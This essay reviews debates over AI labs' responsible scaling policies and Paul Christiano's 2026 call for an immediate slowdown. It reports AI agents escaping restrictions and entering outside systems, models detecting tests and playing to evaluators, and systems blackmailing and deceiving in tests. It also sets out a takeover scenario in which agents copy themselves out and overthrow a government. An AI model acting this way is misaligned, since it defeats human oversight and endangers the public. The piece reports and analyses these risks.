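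The critics had the better argument on this question. Hubinger's climate comparison is about forcing people to endorse a policy, which the critics had not asked for. Christiano and Karnofsky had each published the statement without abandoning RSPs, but they did so as individuals, and the critics' complaint was that the companies' policies did not include it.

### Safety-washing and regulatory capture

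The critic who attacked the overhang argument also accused RSPs of safety-washing, which means making companies look safe without making them safe. Anthropic's policy dealt with catastrophes that a model caused directly, and it let the company's own staff and trustees decide when the risk was too high. The critic argued that if Anthropic persuaded governments to base their rules on this framework, the result would be regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it.

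Adam Scholl thought Amodei had practically admitted this. Under evhub's post, Scholl quoted Amodei's remark that the policy "doesn't slow you down except where it's absolutely necessary". The remark is weak evidence of bad faith, because every conditional pause is meant to let development continue until the condition is met.

Hubinger replied that a company's motives mattered less than whether its policy would make good legislation easier or harder to pass. He thought political influence grows when people use it successfully, as American presidents tend to gain influence by getting bills through Congress. He also argued that voluntary promises make governments' job easy once most companies have made them and a reckless minority has not. Campos expected the companies to lobby for a weak version that officials could not tell from a strong one, and he thought there was too little time to correct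 the mistake. Hubinger expected AI's growing economic importance to keep creating opportunities to legislate.

Karnofsky, like Christiano, valued RSPs because people who disagreed about the danger could all support them. In his 2023 essay on pausing, he put the chance of a world run by misaligned AI between 10 and 90 percent if developers built sufficiently advanced AI soon and on roughly the current path. He knew few people shared this view, but he hoped that even those who cared more about keeping the United States ahead would support RSPs. He thought the companies' promises would serve as a minimum if the public later wanted strict laws, and would be better than nothing if it did not.

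Christiano's critics most feared that responsible scaling policies (RSPs) would satisfy people who would otherwise have demanded strict laws. One critic told him that RSPs were no improvement if people mistook them for sufficient progress. The same critic objected to his calling them a "compromise", arguing that nobody negotiates with a would-be killer over how many limbs to lose. Karnofsky replied that broad support was one point in favour of RSPs but did not settle the matter.

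The two defences diverged over time. Hubinger's plan began with companies promising to stop. In early 2025 a reviewer of his post wrote that "voluntary RSPs are pauses done right" was wrong, although the same claim about RSPs enforced by international regulation might be roughly right. The reviewer no longer saw a likely path to 80 percent of companies having reasonable policies in time, or to durable American regulation if they did. Hubinger replied that he had made government action the second step of his plan. That is true, but the title still overstated what the first step could achieve.

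By then Karnofsky had a more direct interest in the outcome, because he had joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on its RSP. He wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that a substantial voluntary pause had been "not a core goal" of RSPs. He had wanted them to make companies work harder on protections, try out practices that regulators could later adopt, and build agreement about the risks. He thought it was a bad idea to get responsible developers to slow down while others carried on.

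He offered some evidence against the charge of safety-washing. Anthropic had made its models much harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons, and he believed it would not have done so without something very like the RSP. The work needed cooperation from teams across the company that had other priorities, and the written commitment helped secure it. He was unsure whether the result had been worth the effort. He also reported that preparing for the next level had put "distortive pressure" on the company's risk assessment. One of his critics had given a similar warning in 2023, that companies would have more incentive to pass their tests than to make their systems safe.

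Anthony Aguirre of FLI made the most accurate prediction in the original debate. He wrote under evhub's post that the competitive pressures driving a company to scale would also discourage it from pausing alone, and would push it to resume quickly if it did. He wanted developers to prove to an outside body that scaling was safe before they continued. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an Anthropic executive cited competitors when the company dropped its pledge in 2026.

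After Anthropic weakened its policy, people returned to the old arguments. Under a post by thezvi, one commenter looked into whether Yudkowsky or MIRI had called the policy empty beforehand. The commenter found that MIRI had argued, in two papers on the limits of AI evaluations, that tests could not prove a system safe. That criticism is different from saying that Anthropic would not keep its word.

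Pause advocates also continued to say that the warning signs had already arrived. In 2023 Greg Colbourn wrote that the fire alarm had been ringing for months, and that companies claiming not to understand the demand for a pause were like oil companies claiming not to know how to help the climate. "Stop building bigger AIs! It's that simple," he wrote. In July 2026 the computer scientist Stuart Russell told a UN conference that in tests, AI systems were blackmailing, deceiving and launching nuclear weapons, and called these results "flashing red warning lights and fire alarms". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported his remarks, and Maxime Fournes of PauseAI circulated them. Five months earlier, Karnofsky had written that he did not think the catastrophic risk from current systems was high.

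## The November 2026 call to slow down immediately

After the 2023 essay, Christiano became technical director of the US AI Safety Institute and built up the government's ability to test AI models, according to the AI Safety Foundation's *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026*. By autumn 2026 he was running ARC again. He was also a senior technical adviser at NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the institute's successor, as Nichols (2026) noted in *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*.

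On 9 September 2026, Christiano announced that he was joining OpenAI's nonprofit board and its Safety and Security Committee. The committee has the final say on whether OpenAI releases a new model, according to *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026). OpenAI was under scrutiny because its agents had escaped their restrictions and entered outside computer systems without its researchers' knowledge.

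In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of a catastrophic loss of control to an acceptable level. He joined because he thought OpenAI could reduce that risk significantly if it rose to the occasion. He asked the world to judge every developer by behaviour and results that outsiders could verify. At the time, he wanted developers to slow down "as necessary".

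Two months later, Christiano thought a slowdown was necessary. From 9 to 11 November he gave the Hinton Lectures, a public series on AI safety in Toronto hosted by Geoffrey Hinton. Gibbs (2026) reports in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* that Christiano told the audience developers should probably slow down immediately, and not speed up again until they had "the infrastructure to slow down later". On 16 November, Patel published a new interview with him, *Paul Christiano* (2026).

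### From automated research to loss of control

Christiano's argument begins with AI systems doing AI research. If they could do all of it, each improvement in training would yield more and better automated researchers, which could then find the next improvement. In September he wrote that the evidence was very uncertain, but that this loop might be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns and shortages of computing power. Within six months of full automation, developers might then make more progress in algorithms than in the nearly ten years since the invention of the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. He believed the result would be superintelligence, meaning AI systems much better than people at almost everything.

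OpenAI had predicted that it might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months. Christiano's forecast ranged from several months to several years.

By November he had new evidence in the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. In his second lecture he argued that October's advances had surpassed those of the previous decade, and asked what would happen if machine learning progressed the same way. He admitted that machine learning was messier and would be more limited by computing power, but AI companies were putting far more money and attention into automating it.

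The comparison with mathematics is only suggestive, because a computer can easily check a formal proof, whereas researchers often have to train a model to find out whether a new training method works. AI could therefore transform mathematics some years before it transforms AI research. Christiano's forecast allows for such a delay, and his case for acting now requires only a substantial chance of the faster outcome.

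Superintelligence is alarming partly because developers don't know how to make it do what they want. They now train AI agents with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. An agent might learn to pursue the score, or something that usually goes with it, by gathering resources, undermining human control and hiding what it has done. Researchers had long considered this possible in theory, and Christiano thought recent incidents showed it was more than theoretical.

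Developers can correct agents that cheat and grade their work more carefully, and Christiano expected these repairs to help for the next few generations of models. But he did not think any single current approach had better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. The remaining hope is that AI systems will solve the problem themselves while improving one another. Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, wrote that, in Christiano's view, things will probably end badly under this plan unless the systems come up with something clever that people have not yet thought of.

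Developers also could not count on tests to reveal the problem. Christiano said AI systems can recognise a test and already adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator wants. He expected that people would soon find large parts of AI development extremely hard to follow and would have to rely on AI systems to check other AI systems.

Christiano described to Patel a takeover in which a group of agents inside an AI company gains control of the company and copies itself out. Billions of copies take over the infrastructure that depends on the internet and then overthrow the US government. In Toronto he added that such systems could recruit human allies and play people with conflicting goals against each other. If a government tried to shut the systems down, ordinary people might not know whether to blame the AI, the government or the technology companies.

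In 2023 Christiano had expected strong warning signs well before a catastrophe, so he could call it defensible to continue. He now described AI progressing from fairly moderate effects to superhuman ability in a few months. A company that waited for a clear warning might have only those months to confirm it, persuade its rivals and the government, and stop.

### Why developers might be unable to stop later

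Christiano also doubted that stopping would work by then, because someone else could take what the company had built. If OpenAI trained a dangerously capable model and held it back for safety reasons, China could steal the weights, or the methods for producing them, and continue the work. American officials would then have to choose between continuing work they thought unsafe and stopping while China continued. Christiano considered this one of the most likely routes to an extremely bad outcome.

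He worried about unskilled intruders as well as expert spies. He told Patel that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside both OpenAI and Anthropic. He said they had reached Slack, the workplace messaging service, or OpenAI's shared code, with enough access to extract most of the algorithmic work. Patel mentioned researchers who had used Anthropic's model, Claude, to reach OpenAI's internal code.

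Training methods are in some ways harder to protect than weights. The weights of a leading model are a huge file, so a company can help protect them by limiting how much data leaves its computers. But a new training method may fit into a few paragraphs, and employees remember it when they change jobs. Christiano similarly said that improvements in algorithms spread even without theft.

He estimated that fixing security would take months at least, and possibly six to 12, and that there was perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down. Developers might therefore build superintelligence before they could protect it, which is why he did not simply ask them to improve their security while carrying on as before.

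The purpose of a pause had changed since 2023, when he discussed slowing down mainly as a way to gain time. By his 2023 estimate of how much lost ground developers would later make up, a six-month pause now would gain only two or three months. But if developers spent the six months securing their models and methods, they could pause again later without losing the lead to someone who had stolen them, which would be worth much more than the time gained.

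### What would stop and what would continue

In Toronto, Christiano described slowing down as "not training GPT-7, not training bigger, smarter models" while developers improved their safeguards. He did not propose abandoning AI. In the interview, he concentrated on algorithms. While companies' security remained so weak, he wanted them to stop improving reinforcement learning and pre-training, in which a model learns from an enormous body of text and other data. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, took him to mean that developers should put their effort into security and alignment instead.

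The two proposals cover different work, and Christiano's argument supports stopping both kinds. If companies stopped only the bigger models, their researchers could keep improving methods on small ones, and a thief could apply those methods at full scale. Stopping only the new methods would still let companies train a larger model with the old ones.

Christiano was less definite about when the slowdown should end. A company can check its security by hiring people to attack its systems. But he also thought that developers' risk assessment and governance were not mature enough for them to notice problems and respond properly. There is no agreed test for that kind of maturity, so a pause that began with a 12-month security project could last considerably longer.

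### His estimates and their conditions

Christiano gave several probabilities between September and November, for different questions. Wells (2026) reported in *Driverless* that in the first lecture he defined an AI takeover as a situation in which AI systems with their own goals are in control, and anyone who wanted to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during the takeover or shortly afterwards.

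| Date and source | Outcome | Condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 September, Christiano | Catastrophic loss of control within one year | All things considered | 4% |
| 9 September, Christiano | Catastrophic loss of control within three years | All things considered | 15% |
| 9 November, Wells | AI takeover within three years | Development as fast as possible | "Something like a coin flip" |
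| 16 November, Patel | AI takeover within one year | None stated | Nearer 10% than 1% |
| 16 November, Patel | AI takeover within one year | Full speed, without precautions that significantly slow development | Significantly more than 10% |
| 16 November, Patel | Superintelligence within one year | Current trajectory, with no slowdown | Perhaps one in three |

Christiano's September estimate of 15 percent within three years covered every way things might go, including a slowdown, while the coin flip assumed that nobody would slow down. The coin flip therefore does not mean that his three-year estimate had risen to 50 percent. Dellinger (2026) noted in *OpenAI Board Member Tells Audience an AI Accident Is the Most Likely* that Christiano did not expect companies to build as fast as they could.

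The one-year estimates are closer than they look. "More like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" is a rough statement about scale, and 4 percent is closer to 10 than to 1 as a ratio. Still, he had probably become more worried. He said in Toronto that the previous three to six months had been extremely alarming, and that the risk would stay "exceptionally high" even with realistic policy responses. None of these numbers came from a model, and he described the September ones as a way of stating his subjective beliefs.

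*OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"* (Wilkins, 2026) misreported the coin flip as applying to the next year or so instead of three years. It also attributed the words "dead or enslaved" to Christiano. They came from Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, as Dellinger had reported four days earlier.

### The rules he wanted

Christiano thought a slowdown by a few companies would not be enough. His last lecture was about how to govern AI through scientific oversight, shared safety standards and international cooperation. In September he had written that reducing the risk to an acceptable level would require coordination within and between countries, so that precautions were consistent worldwide. Developers could prepare for this on their own by publishing evidence about the risks, showing how well their protections worked and agreeing on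 common standards.

Christiano did not expect competition to produce these precautions. People at an AI company can see a danger and still reason that if they do not build the next model, someone else will. He warned that this attitude could lead to a race to the bottom. The most careful company loses time, while everyone benefits from its caution.

Lawsuits cannot correct that incentive in the worst cases. The threat of damages makes a company careful about harms it could afford to pay for, but no company could pay damages for the deaths of a large part of the population, and after an AI takeover there might be no court to award them.

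Coordination with China also depends on security. If China can freely copy American models and methods, the United States has little to offer in exchange for Chinese restraint, and a promise by American companies to slow down has less effect. Better security would give both governments more reason to negotiate, although it would also protect a company that does not intend to slow down.

### Other proposals to slow down

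In the same month, Amodei proposed speed limits aimed at the self-improvement that worried Christiano. But Amodei opposed a halt, while Christiano wanted to halt the most dangerous work before any law existed. If superintelligence might arrive within a year, Amodei's speed limits could come too late even if Congress supported them. If it is several years away, Amodei has more time to get them passed, and Christiano's pause would sacrifice more than necessary.

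The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has called for a pause on AI research and development, which sounds broader than a halt to larger models and better training algorithms. Its members are at least as worried as Christiano about the next year. One member, Eli Lifland, reviewed new research suggesting that AI is dramatically accelerating its own development, and wrote that humanity might lose control of its future within three to 12 months.

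Geoffrey Irving, a former safety researcher at OpenAI and Google DeepMind who has also been chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, disputed that slowing down requires a vast agreement. In Reed's account of an interview with him, Irving said that fewer than ten people could probably do it together: the heads of the AI companies, the leaders of a couple of countries and potentially some people in China. He complained that the company heads did not want to hear this and were interested only in steps that nobody had to take alone.

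The usual objection to acting alone is that rivals catch up. Christiano's evidence about security weakens this objection, at least for the leading companies. If rivals depend partly on methods that leak from OpenAI and Anthropic, then a leader that stops inventing new methods also slows its rivals. But rivals could still make their own discoveries, and a pause of several years would give them plenty of time to do so.

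Christiano told Patel that a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on it. He admitted that his view was not widely held, and he did not say where anyone at either company stood. His condition is much harder to meet than Irving's, because thousands of people work at the two companies and many would lose money if development slowed.

### Criticism of his seat on OpenAI's board

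Reporters mostly attacked Christiano's role at OpenAI and said little about his argument. Dellinger wrote that if Christiano believed OpenAI was creating technology that could destroy humanity, it was fair to expect more from him than warnings and promises of better oversight. Dellinger also wrote that some researchers raising the alarm work for nonprofits, which can use urgency to raise money, but conceded that this might be too cynical. Wilkins thought Christiano's actions undermined his position, and asked why people with such beliefs would not spend every waking hour "ripping the wires out of the walls".

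The charge of hypocrisy is weak. Christiano said publicly on the day he joined that OpenAI was not doing enough, and a board without him would not obviously be more careful. He would also lose whatever influence he has if he resigned.

Dellinger's question about what Christiano is doing with that influence is better. Christiano gave the interview as a private citizen and said he was not reporting the board's views, so the public cannot tell whether he has asked the board to stop work on training algorithms, or how the other members would respond. His advisory post at NIST makes this more awkward, because he advises the government on AI standards that would affect a company he helps oversee.

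Christiano's seat on the committee may also give him less power than his critics assume. The committee can refuse to release a finished model, but he wants OpenAI to stop before it trains the next one, because a model can be stolen before it is released.
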